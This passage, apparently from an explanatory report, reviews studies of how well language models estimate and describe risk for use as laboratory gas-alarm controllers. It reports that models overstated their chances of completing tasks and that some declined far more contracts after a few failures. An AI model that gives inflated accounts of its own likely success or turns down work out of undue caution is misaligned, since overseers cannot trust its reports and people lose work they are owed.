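The model panels weren't consistently more cautious than human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher probabilities than the human experts that a language model would help someone develop malware, while GPT-5.1's estimates were close to those of one of the two human panels. Both models gave a middle estimate of about 65 mm for how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2050 under strong warming, compared with 120 mm from the human experts. Nobody yet knows which estimate is right.

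A laboratory controller could easily repeat one of the errors. One question was how much ransomware victims pay. According to the briefing, 30 per cent of victims pay, at an average of $550,000 each. Most of the personas began by multiplying the two, which gives $165,000 per attack, but the researchers wanted the amount per payment. The estimates moved much closer to the human ones once the question was clearer. A controller could confuse the injuries expected if a leak is real with the injuries expected per alarm. If an alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, and a real leak would injure four people, the two figures are 4 and 0.04.

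### Words for risk

Warnings may describe a risk in words instead of a number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine language models to turn probabilities into words. Each model was given 100 simulated estimates of the same risk and chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also chose a phrase for how certain the estimate was. The scenarios ranged from floods and cancer to restaurant recommendations.

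GPT-5.4 was by far the best at describing likelihood in words. The values that experts attach to its phrases differed from the risks it was describing by an average of 8 percentage points, with hardly any bias. For most of the other models, which included GPT-4.1-mini and small versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, the average difference was between 24 and 41 points. An error of 30 points would mean, for example, describing a 20 per cent risk with a phrase that experts use for about 50 per cent.

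On average, all nine models overstated the likelihood. How closely their words matched the numbers didn't depend consistently on whether the stakes were high, so they may exaggerate about restaurants as well as floods, rather than out of caution.

Every model described uncertainty poorly. They tended to choose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the spread of the estimates, and even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 out of 1, or 0.57 when the spread was measured another way. That would be a serious weakness in an emergency, because "probably no leak, and all the sensors agree" calls for a different response from "probably no leak, but two sensors are broken".

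The models did no better when given the exact likelihood than when they had to work it out from the 100 estimates, so the difficulty was in choosing words to describe it. A controller can do that without a language model by using a fixed table that assigns one phrase to each range of probabilities.

### Confidence and willingness to act

A model that controls equipment also has to judge whether its own response will work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chances of completing programming tasks before attempting them. All the models overestimated their chances. The Claude models became less overconfident with each more capable version, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

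In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline a series of contracts, each of which earned them $1 if they succeeded and cost them $1 if they failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could complete about half of them. After a few failures, some models, particularly the Claude Sonnet models, declined far more contracts, although their stated confidence had fallen only a little. These models were overconfident and risk-averse.

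Overconfidence and aversion to risk can cancel out. Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 70 per cent when the true figure is 50, but accepts a gamble only when its estimate is above 75 per cent. It declines, which avoids a gamble with no expected profit. If an engineer corrected only the aversion to risk, the model would start to take bad gambles.

Overconfidence would be dangerous if a controller had to decide whether it had stopped a leak. The earlier figures treat a missed leak as 500 times as bad as an evacuation, so people should stay in the building only if the repair is more than 99.8 per cent likely to have worked. If a model estimated 99.9 per cent when the true figure was 95 per cent, it would keep them there, and the expected harm would be 25 times that of evacuating. Programming tasks are very different from closing valves, but a second sensor reading after the repair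 would be a better basis for the decision than the model's confidence.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how dangerous a model rates a situation separately from what it then does, which distinguishes an overcautious estimate from a low threshold. They gave 100 people and six models the same three tasks of steering a drone, prioritizing patients and investing money. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed each decision on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive.

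For a given level of perceived danger, the models behaved much like the average person. Some people were far more cautious than any of the models and some far more aggressive, although six models would probably cover a narrower range than 100 people anyway. The study therefore does not support the idea that language models generally act too cautiously on the danger they perceive. It does not establish whether they perceive too much or too little danger, and LABSHIELD found the problem in their perception.

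The ratings were sometimes unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same drone conditions identically every time, whereas Qwen3-Max's ratings had a standard deviation of about half their average. A controller with ratings that variable could evacuate a building for one alarm and ignore the next with the same readings. Running each recorded alarm through the model many times would reveal this problem before the controller was put into use.

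Five of the six models ranked in almost the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. A laboratory would therefore have to test a model's decisions on gas alarms directly, because a model that is cautious in a hospital test might not be cautious in a laboratory.
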